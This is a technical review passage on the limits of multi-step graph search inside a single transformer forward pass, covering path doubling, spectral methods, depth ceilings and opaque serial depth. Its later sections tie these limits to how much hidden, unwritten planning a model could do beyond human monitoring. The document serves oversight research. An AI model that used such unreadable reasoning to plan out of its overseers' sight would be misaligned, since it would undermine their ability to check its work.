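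The detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves upwards. The model also had a different token for a vertex depending on whether it starts or ends an edge, which makes the lookup easier.

### Distances between edge embeddings

A third study, *Spectral Journey* (Cohen, Gromov and colleagues, 2025), found no step-by-step search in two-layer causal transformers trained to write out shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 vertices. These models reached 99.4 percent accuracy on graphs outside the training data, while one-layer models failed.

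Their explanation uses the line graph, which has a vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the original edges share an endpoint. The eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the line graph, its normalised Laplacian, give every edge a set of coordinates, and edges that are close in the graph tend to have similar coordinates. A path can then follow these distances:

1. Take all edges at the current vertex and all edges at the target.
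2. Find the closest pair, with one edge from each group.
3. Move along the edge at the current vertex, and repeat.

In a graph with edges A–B, B–C, C–D and B–E, the first informative eigenvector assigns 0.44 to both A–B and B–E, −0.29 to B–C and −0.73 to C–D. To get from B to D, the procedure compares the three edges at B with C–D, the only edge at D. B–C differs from C–D by 0.44 and the other two differ by 1.17, so the path moves to C.

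In the trained models, the token that closes each edge in the input held an embedding of that edge after the first layer. The distances between these embeddings closely matched the spectral distances, with a correlation of 0.92 in the four-head model. In the second layer, one head attended to the edges at the current vertex and another to the edges at the target, as the procedure requires.

Cohen and colleagues also ran the procedure without a neural network, and it found the shortest path in 99.3 percent of cases. That figure is probably too favourable, because they seem to have chosen the number of eigenvectors for each graph by checking whether the path was right, which a model cannot do. One eigenvector was enough for about 80 percent of graphs, and for the others they added more until the procedure worked.

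The match between distances is also only a correlation. Any embedding that places nearby edges close together would agree somewhat with the spectral one. Cohen and colleagues averaged the distances over 100 reshufflings of each graph because the causal mask prevents an edge's token from attending to later edges. The embedding in a single forward pass is therefore presumably less accurate.

As predicted, models needed more coordinates than the graph had edges. The graphs could have up to 45 edges, and width 64 was enough, but width 32 was enough only when the graphs were limited to 25 edges. However, a method that simply reserves a coordinate for each edge would lead to the same prediction.

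The models' small depth is better evidence that they do something other than doubling. If the first layer only joined the ends of each edge and the second performed one merge, the models could follow a path for only two edges, but they solved paths of up to nine edges.

### What favours one method over another

The three studies differ in so many respects that no single one can account for the difference in method.

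| | Saparov and colleagues | Brinkmann and colleagues | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | directed, acyclic, up to 41 vertices | binary trees, 16 vertices | undirected, 3 to 10 vertices |
| Layers | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Attention | unmasked | causal | causal |
| Output | next vertex | path from root to leaf | shortest path |
| Method | joins sets in most layers | one edge per layer, then joins stretches | compares distances between edges |
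| Main evidence | changes to single attention weights and inputs | swapped head outputs and workspace tokens | correlations and attention patterns |

The tree model can climb probably mainly because the route from the goal back to the root never branches. Every vertex in a tree has at most one parent, so one token can follow the route. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) notes about the same task that finding the path from the root requires first finding the path from the goal and then reversing it. In Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs, a vertex can have several parents and several children, so a search in either direction may have to track many vertices.

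Path length relative to depth also matters. The tree model climbs one step at a time when five steps are enough, and combines stretches of the path only when it is longer. Lookaheads of up to 20 are too long for a six-layer model to follow one step per layer. Two layers are too few even for doubling the distance covered at each layer, so a two-layer model has to rely on approximate methods, which may work well enough on graphs of ten vertices.

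Embedding distances also seem to suit graphs that never change. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) trained models on a single fixed star graph, so they had to store its edges in their weights instead of reading them from the input. The models learned to find paths to endpoints that had not appeared in their path-finding examples. A model trained on one graph can arrange the vertices once so that distances reflect the graph's structure, while a model given a new graph each time has to compute such an arrangement during the forward pass.

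Trained models do not advance at a single speed, even on one task. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026), looped transformers learned to follow a chain of links for eight steps. With eight loops, some runs advanced mainly one vertex per loop and others mainly two. With six loops, one vertex per loop was too slow to complete the eight steps, and the model advanced at an irregular pace. Sesodia and colleagues also found differences between training runs on their cycle task. In one run with an eight-layer block, the model reached the fourth vertex after two loops and the sixth after three, far slower than doubling would allow.

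## How far each layer reaches after training, and on which data

In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analyse, each layer triples the reach rather than doubling it, and they prove that nonnegative weights cannot do better. This limit divides training graphs into those that a model can solve by following paths and those that it cannot. If the training data contain too many graphs of the second kind, the model learns to rely on how many neighbours each vertex has.

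### A transformer that appends instead of adding

The graphs are undirected. Each vertex has one token, which starts with the vertex's row of the adjacency matrix A, including a 1 on the diagonal. The model outputs a score for every pair of vertices, and a positive score means the two are connected.

Instead of adding its update to the residual stream, each layer of a disentangled transformer appends it as new coordinates, so the output of every layer stays separate. With one row of h for each token, the model computes

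$$h_0=[I,\,A],\qquad h_\ell=\Bigl[h_{\ell-1},\ \tfrac1n\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(h_{\ell-1}W_\ell h_{\ell-1}^{\top}\bigr)\,h_{\ell-1}\Bigr],$$

where square brackets place matrices side by side, I is the identity matrix and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The matrix W_ℓ combines the usual query and key matrices. The model has no softmax, no value matrix and no feedforward part. After the last layer, it adds up all the n × n blocks of h to get the scores.

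Each layer appends as many coordinates as it receives, so the width doubles with each layer, from 2n at the start to 2^(L+1)·n after L layers. With 64 vertices and three layers, each token ends up with 1,024 coordinates.

### Three factors in every attention step

Suppose every W_ℓ is the identity matrix. Since A is symmetric, the attention scores in the first layer are

$$[I,\,A]\,[I,\,A]^{\top}=I+A^2,$$

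and multiplying them by the stored vectors gives

$$(I+A^2)\,[I,\,A]=[\,I+A^2,\ A+A^3\,].$$

The entries of A³ are positive for exactly the pairs of vertices at most three edges apart. A later layer turns a block containing A^r into one containing A^r·A^r·A^r = A^(3r), so after L layers the highest power is A^(3^L). No term in the sum is negative, so the final scores are positive for exactly the pairs within 3^L edges of each other.

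The three factors come from the query, the key and the value. If every token stores the vertices within r edges of its own vertex, two tokens have a positive score when their sets overlap, that is, when their vertices are at most 2r edges apart. Each token then copies the other's set, which extends r edges further. On a chain of ten vertices, the set at vertex 1 grows as follows.

| Layer | Set at vertex 1 before | Farthest token with an overlapping set | Set at that token | Set at vertex 1 afterwards |
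|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | vertex 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 4 |
| 2 | 1 to 4 | vertex 7 | 4 to 10 | 1 to 10 |

The network of Ma and Sojoudi only doubles its reach with each layer, because each key holds a single vertex name. A query can match only tokens whose vertex is already in its set, at most r edges away. Using whole sets as keys is easy in undirected graphs, but in a directed graph with edges A→B and C→B, the sets at A and C would overlap at B though neither vertex can reach the other. The keys would instead have to hold the vertices that can reach a token's vertex, so each token would need a second set.

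Tripling the reach with each layer instead of doubling it saves a constant factor, so a path of 1,000 edges takes seven layers instead of ten. At small depths, the input format makes a larger difference. With three layers, Ma and Sojoudi's network has a horizon of 2 edges, compared with 27 for Ye and colleagues' model, because Ma and Sojoudi's network reads an edge list and has to gather each vertex's neighbours first. They prove that even finding the only child of a given vertex in one layer requires heads times width times precision to be at least proportional to the number of edges. Ye and colleagues' model can skip the gathering because its tokens start with complete rows.

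The growing width makes the model easier to analyse, but each layer would still triple the reach without it. If the n coordinates started as A and a layer added its output to them, they would hold A + A³/n after one layer, which is positive in the same entries as A³.

The construction assumes exact arithmetic. With identity weights, three layers and 64 vertices, the score for the two ends of a 27-edge chain is 64⁻¹³, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. A trained model needs much larger weights to turn a score this small into a confident prediction that the two vertices are connected.

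### Why nonnegative weights cannot reach further

Ye and colleagues also prove a matching limit. For any choice of nonnegative weights, an L-layer disentangled transformer misclassifies at least one pair of nodes in some graph of diameter 3^L + 1, provided that n is at least (7/3)·3^L + 2. Unlike the lower bounds on depth for general transformers, this theorem does not depend on an unproved conjecture. Because the weights are nonnegative, later steps cannot cancel a positive value, so each positive value can be traced to its source.

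The proof has two cases. In one, a layer gives a positive attention score to some pair of vertices u and v that are not connected. This score is a sum of nonnegative products, so at least one product is positive, and its factors can be traced to input entries involving at most 4·3^(L−1) vertices. We can build a new graph from only the edges in those entries and a separate chain of 3^L + 2 other vertices. The same product is still positive and no other term can offset it, so the model still marks u and v as connected. The chain gives the graph its diameter of 3^L + 1, and the two vertex counts add up to the (7/3)·3^L + 2 in the theorem.

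In the other case, no layer gives a positive score to vertices in different components. On a graph without edges, every column of h is then nonzero in only one row, so we can label the column with that row's vertex. By induction, after ℓ layers, a token has a positive entry in a column labelled j only if its vertex is within 3^ℓ edges of j.

Suppose token i gets a new positive entry in such a column by copying from token k. By the induction hypothesis, k is within 3^(ℓ−1) edges of j. For i and k to have a positive score, they need positive entries in two columns that W_ℓ links. These columns must have the same label a, because otherwise we could place the edges behind the two entries in separate components and get a positive score between the components, which this case excludes. So i and k are each within 3^(ℓ−1) edges of a, and i is at most 3·3^(ℓ−1) = 3^ℓ edges from j. A pair at distance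 3^L + 1 therefore gets a score of zero, although it is connected.

The theorem does not cover negative weights or feedforward parts, both of which ordinary transformers have.

### The same limits in trained models

To test the limit, Ye and colleagues trained a two-layer disentangled transformer on graphs with 24 vertices (20, according to the appendix) and a three-layer one on graphs with 64 vertices. They used Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of vertices has an edge with the same probability, independently of the others. They trained each model on a billion graphs and allowed its weights to be negative. They tracked the greatest distance at which the model classified at least 99 percent of vertex pairs correctly. This distance levelled off at 9 edges for two layers and 27 for three.

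A two-layer standard transformer also stopped at 9. It had an ordinary residual stream, a feedforward part and a width of 512, though its attention used ReLU instead of softmax.

This is good evidence that trained layers can triple their reach, since doubling from single edges would have given a reach of 4 and 8. But it does not show that the models identify connectivity correctly. Only connected pairs have a distance, so the test detects missed paths but not false connections between separate components.

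### Counting neighbours instead of following paths

False connections were a serious problem. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer standard transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices and an edge probability of 0.08, which gives each vertex an average of about 1.5 neighbours. The models got every pair of vertices right on almost all new graphs of the same kind. The share of graphs without a mistake fell to nearly zero when the graphs consisted of two separate ten-vertex chains or two separate ten-vertex cliques, in which all vertices are joined to each other by edges.

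Limited reach cannot explain this, because two layers can cover the greatest distance in both the chains (9) and the cliques (1). Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

The explanation starts from a symmetry. Renumbering the vertices of a graph does not change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer respects this symmetry and the weights are nonnegative, each n × n block of W_ℓ has the form aI + bJ, where J is the matrix of all ones. If X is a block of stored values and **1** is a column of ones, such a weight block adds

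$$X(aI+bJ)X^{\top}=a\,XX^{\top}+b\,(X\mathbf 1)(X\mathbf 1)^{\top}$$

to the attention scores. For X = A, the term with a counts the neighbours that two vertices have in common. This is what the paper calls the algorithmic channel, and across layers it multiplies adjacency matrices. The term with b multiplies the two vertices' degrees, meaning their numbers of neighbours, with each vertex also counting itself. This is the heuristic channel, and it ignores whether any path joins the two.

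Two vertices from different cliques have no common neighbours, so the algorithmic channel contributes 0. Each has degree 10, so the heuristic channel contributes 100b, and any positive b produces a false connection. The heuristic channel works much better on sparse random graphs, because vertices with many neighbours usually belong to the same large component.

Models with one, two and three layers came close to the form aI + bJ, although they were not constrained to it. Ye and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a model with nonnegative weights has the full reach of 3^L and its output respects the symmetry, the heuristic channel cannot contribute to that output.

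### Which graphs reward the shortcut

In their analysis of training, Ye and colleagues convert a score z into a probability p = 1 − e^(−αz) that the pair is connected, where α is a positive constant. Suppose that a small increase in b raises the score of pair (i, j) at the rate D_ij, which is never negative. The loss then changes in proportion to the average over training graphs of

$$\sum_{\text{not connected}} D_{ij}\;-\sum_{\text{connected}}\frac{1-p_{ij}}{p_{ij}}\,D_{ij}.$$

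Training lowers b if this is positive and raises b if it is negative. An unconnected pair always has weight 1. A connected pair has weight 1/9 if the model gives it a probability of 90 percent, but 99 if the model gives it only 1 percent. A few connected pairs with very low probabilities can therefore outweigh many unconnected ones.

The algorithmic channel gives pairs beyond the model's reach a score of zero however long training lasts, so only the heuristic channel can raise their scores. Connected graphs with a diameter above 3^L therefore push b up. Disconnected graphs within reach push b down once the model has learned most of their connected pairs.

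A one-layer model trained on 4,096 graphs of eight vertices went through both stages. Both channels grew for about the first 200 of 10,000 steps, while the model still scored most of the connected pairs too low. The heuristic channel then shrank, and the algorithmic channel kept growing.

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* proves less about the outcome of training than its title suggests. Its theorem shows that gradient descent with nonnegative weights and a penalty on their size drives b to zero if the expression above is positive wherever training settles. Ye and colleagues do not prove that any particular set of training graphs meets this condition. Driving b to zero also only prevents false connections. The paper's corollary states that the model then reaches the full 3^L, but the lemma it relies on shows only that the model cannot reach further.

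### Training on graphs within reach

The proposed remedy is to leave graphs with a diameter above 3^L out of the training data. In a one-layer model, this raised the algorithmic channel's share of the sum of squared weights to nearly 100 percent, and the heuristic channel never grew. When Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer standard transformer only on 20-vertex graphs with a diameter of at most 9, it generalised to the two chains and did better on the two cliques.

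The disentangled model still made no mistakes on two chains when a small share of the training graphs were beyond its reach, as long as the algorithmic channel kept more than about 90 percent of the squared weights.

Leaving out too many graphs also causes failures. Ye and colleagues varied the maximum graph diameter in the training data of a one-layer model. The model has a reach of 3, and they tested it on two chains within an eight-vertex graph. The chain lengths below are apparently in edges.

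| Greatest diameter in training | Two chains of length 2 | Two chains of length 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | learned | failed |
| 3 | learned | learned |
| 4 | struggled | struggled |

The training data must therefore include graphs at the limit of the model's reach, but few beyond it. Saparov and colleagues likewise found that success at search depended on the training distribution.

This explanation does not account for why adding layers failed to fix the errors on chains and cliques. A three-layer model has a reach of 27 edges, and a graph with 20 vertices has a diameter of at most 19, so no training graph should reinforce the shortcut by exceeding the model's reach. Ye and colleagues attribute failures of deeper models to a lack of training graphs at the limit of their reach. This could explain errors at distances that are rare in training, but hardly the errors on cliques, where all distances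 are 1. Another possible cause is that training strengthens the heuristic channel whenever the model gives a connected pair too low a score, even if the pair is within reach.

Using the remedy on a large model would also require knowing the model's reach in advance. The value 3^L comes from undirected graphs with at most 64 vertices, complete rows as input and a training label for every pair. The analysis of the two channels also assumes symmetric, nonnegative weights. Ye and colleagues measured the standard transformer's reach and how well its outputs respected the symmetry, but they did not trace the two channels in its weights.

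### Seven theories against trained models

Kolaitis and Sengupta describe relating expressivity results to the behaviour of trained models as a central challenge. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* attempts this for seven theories and 19 tasks. Two of the theories, based on TC0 and on massively parallel computation, underlie the lower bounds on depth. A task is easy under the first if it can be solved in constant depth, and under the second if it can be solved in a constant number of rounds, however long the input. Under both, directed and undirected reachability are hard and the other 17 tasks are easy.

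The study trained causal transformers with four layers and width 256 on inputs of size 8 to 256. It counted a task as solved at 90 percent, on a scale where the best constant answer scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100. In a second experiment, it trained models of several designs on sizes up to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. In a third, it gave the tasks to five pretrained language models with reasoning switched off. The table shows how many of the two theories' predictions held. Some tasks did not apply in every experiment.

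| Experiment | Predicted easy and solved | Predicted hard and not solved |
|---|---|---|
| Same size as in training | 8 of 17 | 2 of 2 |
| Up to eight times the training size | 6 of 14 | 2 of 2 |
| Pretrained language models | 2 of 15 | 2 of 2 |

An "easy" prediction therefore does not reliably indicate what a model will learn in training. Both "hard" predictions were correct, but probably not for the reason proposed in the theories. In theory, a fixed number of layers fails once graphs become large enough, but the four-layer models already failed on graphs with eight vertices and eight edges. They also failed to learn to tell whether a particular edge was in the list, which involves no path. Edge lookup became learnable at nearly every size when the query came before the edges and every edge had its own label. The failures on reachability are therefore more likely to come from training than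 from a limit on depth.

The training signal was very small. Each run used at most 65,536 different examples, shown about 524,000 times in total, each with a single yes/no answer. Ye and colleagues used a billion graphs, each with labels for all 190 pairs of vertices. The 12-layer models of Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues did learn connectivity, but mostly on dense graphs with short distances.

Results on the k-hop task are similar. The four-layer models learned one hop at every size and two hops only on strings of eight letters. They did not learn three hops at any size. The four-layer models of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky reached four hops, but they trained on all chain lengths at once and had to answer at every position. Here each model trained on a single number of hops and had to answer only at the end, so it had no shorter chains to learn from first.

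The best of the pretrained models could find a single edge among 128, but none of them solved reachability at that size. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved both reachability tasks on graphs with up to 128 vertices.

Theory can predict the depth trained models need more closely when it describes the operations they must perform. C-RASP, another of the seven theories, is a programming language for transformers whose attention heads average evenly over earlier tokens and so can only count. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves that for a certain family of languages L₁, L₂, L₃, …, a transformer of this kind with k layers can recognise L_(k+2) but not L_(k+3). Each extra layer therefore adds one step instead of multiplying the reach. The depth that trained transformers needed closely matched this prediction.

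C-RASP also did best in the comparison of theories, with 16 of 19 predictions correct for inputs of the training size. But it wrongly classed a single hop as hard, because its heads cannot select a token by its content. Path doubling and tripling both depend on such lookups, so C-RASP's success with counting tasks is weak evidence of how many layers a trained model needs to search a graph.

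## How large a search one forward pass can hold

A transformer's horizon, the longest path it can search, grows exponentially with its number of layers, but the search must also store its results. Width times precision limits the set of vertices that one token can store, and the number of tokens limits how many intermediate results the network can compute in parallel. For path doubling on directed graphs, models of current size reach these two limits long before their horizon limits the search.

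### Layers against tokens

For a graph with n vertices, Merrill and Sabharwal's connectivity network has 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers, one token for each pair of vertices and one padding token for each triple. The number of layers therefore limits how large a graph the network can handle, and the size of the graph determines how many tokens it needs.

| Layers | Doublings | Vertices | Matrix tokens | Padding tokens |
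|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | 8 | 64 | 512 |
| 32 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 | 2,097,152 |
| 48 | 15 | 32,768 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 80 | 31 | 2.1 billion | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ | about 10²⁸ |

Merrill and Sabharwal state the limits of 128 and 2.1 billion vertices in their introduction and call the second practically unbounded, which is true only as far as the number of layers is concerned. Their simplified formula, 2^((d−20)/2) vertices for d layers, gives half these limits because it allows for one more doubling than necessary.

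A million-token context can hold a graph of at most 99 vertices, since 99³ + 99² is 980,100 and 100³ alone would fill it. Searching that graph takes seven doublings, or 32 layers. Any further layers would extend the search to lengths greater than the longest path the graph could contain.

Kimi K3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to Kimi (2026). Its model card lists 93 layers and a context of 1,048,576 tokens. By the formula, 92 layers are enough for 137 billion vertices, but the context has room for only 101 vertices. Also, 69 of the layers use a form of linear attention that compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory, which is poorly suited to looking up one matrix entry among thousands. If only the other 24 layers counted, the formula would allow three doublings, enough for eight vertices.

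Spare layers can partly make up for missing tokens. The network could test the midpoints in four batches, with about a quarter of the padding tokens and two layers per batch. In a context as long as K3's, this would raise the limit from 101 vertices to 159 and require 18 + 8 · 8 = 82 layers.

### How many vertices one token can hold

A token needs n bits to store an arbitrary set of reachable vertices, because there are 2ⁿ possible sets. Ma and Sojoudi apply the same count to the set of visited vertices to argue that their O(n) width is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum for exact depth-first search.

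K3's token vectors have 7,168 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 114,688 bits in total, so no scheme could store an arbitrary subset of more than 114,688 vertices in one vector. If each vertex gets its own coordinate, the limit is 7,168 vertices. Ma and Sojoudi's layout needs 19n + 5 coordinates to hold the names, memories and working space for n vertices, so it would fit 377. Twelve layers are enough to cover every path in a graph of that size, which would again leave most of K3's layers unused.

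Small sets take less space because there are far fewer of them. A set of 1,000 vertices out of a million takes about 11,400 bits. But the sets grow with each doubling, and a set of half the vertices takes almost exactly a million bits.

The table of vertex pairs takes n² bits for a graph with n vertices, or about 580 petabytes for 2.1 billion vertices. At any one layer, all the token vectors in a full K3 context hold about 15 gigabytes, enough for the table of a 347,000-vertex graph if the model used every bit for it.

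These counts apply to path doubling on directed graphs. For undirected connectivity, the algorithm that merges vertices needs little more memory than the graph itself, so much larger graphs could in principle fit in one forward pass.

### Short paths through enormous graphs

A search over many vertices can need fewer layers than a search over few if its paths are shorter. In a chain of 99 vertices, the longest path has 98 edges and takes seven doublings. A binary tree with 20 levels of branching has about 2.1 million vertices, over 20,000 times as many, but no path from its root has more than 20 edges, so five doublings are enough.

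So far, the input has listed every edge. In puzzles, games and most planning problems, it instead contains rules that determine which moves are legal in each state. Rubik's Cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, and every one is at most 20 moves from solved. Five doublings would cover 20 moves, but they would need a table with a row for every state. Even a puzzle with 20 on/off switches has 2²⁰ states, exactly as many as K3's context has tokens, so a table of pairs of states would not fit.

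A looped transformer with logarithmic depth and polynomial padding cannot solve every case of reachability in graphs described by rules, and the proof needs no conjecture. Reachability in such graphs is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The transformer stays within TC1, and a machine with memory of order log² n can evaluate TC1 circuits. By the space hierarchy theorem, which shows that more memory solves more problems, PSPACE contains problems that no machine with memory of order log² n can solve. The transformer may still solve many cases of rule-defined reachability with heuristics.

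### Small inputs that logarithmic depth leaves out

Transformers of logarithmic depth probably cannot solve some problems even though the input spells out every detail. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include evaluating a circuit and deciding whether a set of Horn clauses is satisfiable. These problems are complete for P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so logarithmic depth cannot solve them unless NC = P.

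A Horn clause is a rule with any number of premises and at most one conclusion, such as "if A and B, then C". If every rule has a single premise, deriving a conclusion is a graph reachability problem. Doubling works here because two implications combine into a third, and a table of n² entries can hold them all. With two premises per rule, the conclusions that follow depend on the whole set of statements established so far, and a complete table would need 2ⁿ rows. A network can still apply all the rules in parallel at each stage, but a derivation with 50 stages then takes at least 50 layers.

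Small changes to a problem can move it across this boundary. Recognising the strings of a fixed context-free grammar is in AC1, so logarithmic depth is enough, but the task becomes P-complete when the grammar is part of the input.

Planning changes in a similar way. If the input lists all states and every action has one certain outcome, finding a plan means finding a path. If actions have random outcomes, the task becomes planning in a Markov decision process, which *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives as an example of a polynomial-time problem that low-depth circuits probably cannot solve. Planning is also harder against an opponent. When two players take turns choosing edges in an explicit graph, deciding whether one of them can force a visit to t is P-complete.

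### Look-ahead behind each written move

A model that writes out its search does not have to fit all of it into one forward pass. In Ma and Sojoudi's look-ahead depth-first search, the model writes one vertex per pass, and each pass checks which of the next vertices are close to the target. With a horizon of L edges, a search at vertex u follows this rule:

1. Consider the unvisited children of u that are at most L − 1 edges from the target. If there are any, move to the first of them in a fixed order.
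2. Otherwise, move to the first unvisited child of u.
3. If u has no unvisited child, go back to the vertex from which the search first reached u.

The network implements the rule by adding up scores. An unvisited child that passes the distance test gets 6, any other unvisited child gets 2, and the vertex to return to gets 1. A bonus of less than 1/4 breaks ties.

The test checks whether a child is close enough but does not compare the children that pass. Ma and Sojoudi give an example with the edges u→v, u→g and v→g, where g is the target and the horizon is 2. Both v and g pass. If v comes first in the order, the search makes two moves to reach g, which is one edge from u.

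The detour can pass through every vertex in the graph. Suppose a chain has 999 vertices, each with an extra edge to g, and g comes last in the order. The next vertex in the chain always passes the test, so the search follows the entire chain and reaches g after 999 moves, however long the horizon. Ordinary depth-first search, without the look-ahead, would make the same 999 moves.

The test can also send the search into a dead end, because it measures distance in the whole graph, including visited vertices. With edges u→v, v→u and u→g and a horizon of 3, v passes the test because the route v→u→g has two edges. The search moves from u to v, but v's only edge leads back to u, which has already been visited, so the search has to backtrack to u before moving to g.

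Ma and Sojoudi therefore prove their efficiency bound for a stronger policy, which picks the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited vertices. If n vertices are reachable from the start and n is at least L + 2, the worst-case ratio of the shortest distance to the number of written moves is

$$\frac{L+1}{2n-L-3}.$$

With 1,000 vertices and eight layers, which give a horizon of 33, this is 34/1,964, or about 1.7 percent. In the worst case, even this policy needs 1,964 moves, compared with 1,996 with a horizon of 1, because it has to explore dead ends whenever the target is beyond the horizon. With 13 layers, the horizon covers the whole graph and the policy always takes a shortest path. Ma and Sojoudi do not claim that their network implements this policy.

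### The depth ceiling on star graphs

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured how many steps language models can plan within one forward pass. They use star graphs with k branches of m vertices each. The model reads the edges in random order, with random vertex names, followed by the centre and the end of one branch. It has to name the first vertex on that branch. All branches look alike, so the model has to trace the path between the centre and the given end to do better than guessing. Xu and colleagues leave out m = 2, because a single edge lookup solves it.

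Each model trains on a single depth m with no intermediate targets, so it gets no credit for tracing part of a branch. A depth counts as reached if the model's accuracy is significantly above random guessing, at a threshold of 10⁻⁵, for at least one of k = 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth reached |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 8 layers and 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
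| Qwen 2.5-7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B and Qwen 3-8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off | examples in the prompt | 7 |

These depths are far below what the architecture allows, since seven steps take only three doublings. The small transformer failed at four steps, although it had enough layers to trace them one edge at a time. Versions with 16 and 32 layers failed too. Lack of workspace cannot be the reason either, because all the fine-tuned models failed on a star with two branches of six vertices, which has only 13 vertices in total.

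Training is the more likely cause. Wang and colleagues proved that a model trained only on long chains of permutations gets no measurable reward for partial progress. Saparov and colleagues trained a six-layer model on a mix of short and long searches, and it handled lookaheads of up to 20. Xu and colleagues also distinguish discovering a method from carrying it out. When they trained the model to write out the route from the target back to the centre, it solved stars with 20 steps after 20 training updates. By gradually removing the written steps, they also got the small transformer to solve six steps without writing them out, although only on stars with two branches.

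Models fine-tuned on five steps still beat random guessing on eight, although training directly on six or more steps failed. According to one passage in the paper, GPT-4o managed four more steps than it had trained on, which would make nine.

Xu and colleagues found signs that the models follow the branch backwards. In the small transformer, successful runs with three or more branches concentrated attention on the edges between target and centre, while failed runs spread it almost evenly over all branches. When Qwen 2.5-7B answered incorrectly on deeper stars, 95 percent of its answers were vertices further along the correct branch, as if it had stopped too soon. This looks more like following edges one at a time than doubling, but the paper reports no intervention that would distinguish the two.

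The exact ceiling is uncertain. At depth five, GPT-4o solved stars with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but failed with 4, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded with 4 and 5 but failed with 2, 3 and 10. These gaps suggest that the results depend partly on luck in training, so more runs could raise the ceiling. GPT-4o also had only 100 training examples per setting.

Deployed models learn from text that contains short and long chains of reasoning, so experiments that train on a single depth may underestimate them. The result for GPT-5.4, which was not trained on the task, is more informative about deployed models. But GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

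### Chains of facts without written steps

Other measurements use facts instead of graphs. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two invented facts without writing down the intermediate step, but could when one of the facts was real.

Newer models do better. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested models on questions they had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. One question was which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. If every hop had the same independent chance of success, their two-hop scores would predict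 three-hop scores of 46 and 17 percent. Both models scored lower than that, though the three-hop questions may also contain harder facts.

*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models during pretraining on general text. When the prompt asked directly for a person's year of birth, every model scored at least 99 percent. When the model first had to identify another person, without writing the name, most models stayed close to random guessing. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50 percent, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

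Long chains are therefore difficult for models in practice, but these tests provide little evidence about path doubling, because a model that stores the facts in its weights has no second stretch of path to join to the first.

### Counting serial steps between words

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose opaque serial depth, a measure of how much sequential computation a model can do between readable outputs. They convert the model into a circuit whose gates each combine at most two numbers. The depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that does not pass through readable text. A sum of n numbers adds log₂ n to the length, because the additions can be arranged in a tree. By their calculation, the depth is at most 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 11,662 for the largest.

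Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define more precisely what counts as readable. The model must have learned to produce the output from human text or similar media, training must not have added tokens without such a meaning, and the model must still treat the output as that kind of data. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and context length S, they estimate a depth of

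$$L\left(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\right).$$

A standard transformer with K3's 93 layers, width and context would have a depth of 93 · 89 = 8,277. K3's actual depth is higher because of its linear attention. Sheffield and colleagues found no depth above 17,000 among open models with a written chain of thought.

These numbers measure circuit depth, not steps of reasoning. One Boolean doubling on a graph of 101 vertices takes eight levels of two-input gates, one for the AND and seven for the OR over midpoints. A depth of 8,277 would allow more than a thousand doublings, but the graph needs only seven. Most of a transformer's circuit depth is used to add up long vectors, and Merrill and Sabharwal's network performs one doubling every two layers.

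Opaque serial depth is more useful for comparing architectures:

- A looped transformer multiplies the depth of the block by the number of loops.
- In a continuous chain of thought, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of unwritten steps, so a thousand steps make it a thousand times as great.
- If a looped model lets early loops read what late loops stored at previous tokens, depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

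The bound also depends on which states count as readable. DiffusionGemma revises a whole block of text over many passes, and each pass gives the next one vectors as well as words. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate a bound of 608,016 if people cannot read those intermediate states and 23,571 if they can. The bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model is 21,235, which is above Sheffield and colleagues' maximum of 17,000, presumably because the two groups calculate their bounds differently.

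Companies rarely publish the depth of their closed models. After concerns about GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's chief scientist said that the depth of its computation graph is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models. Doubling a model's layers would roughly square its horizon, but if the number of tokens is the limit, it would barely enlarge the graphs that path doubling can search. It would help more with tasks that need many sequential stages, such as deriving conclusions from rules with several premises.

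### From the theorems to hidden planning

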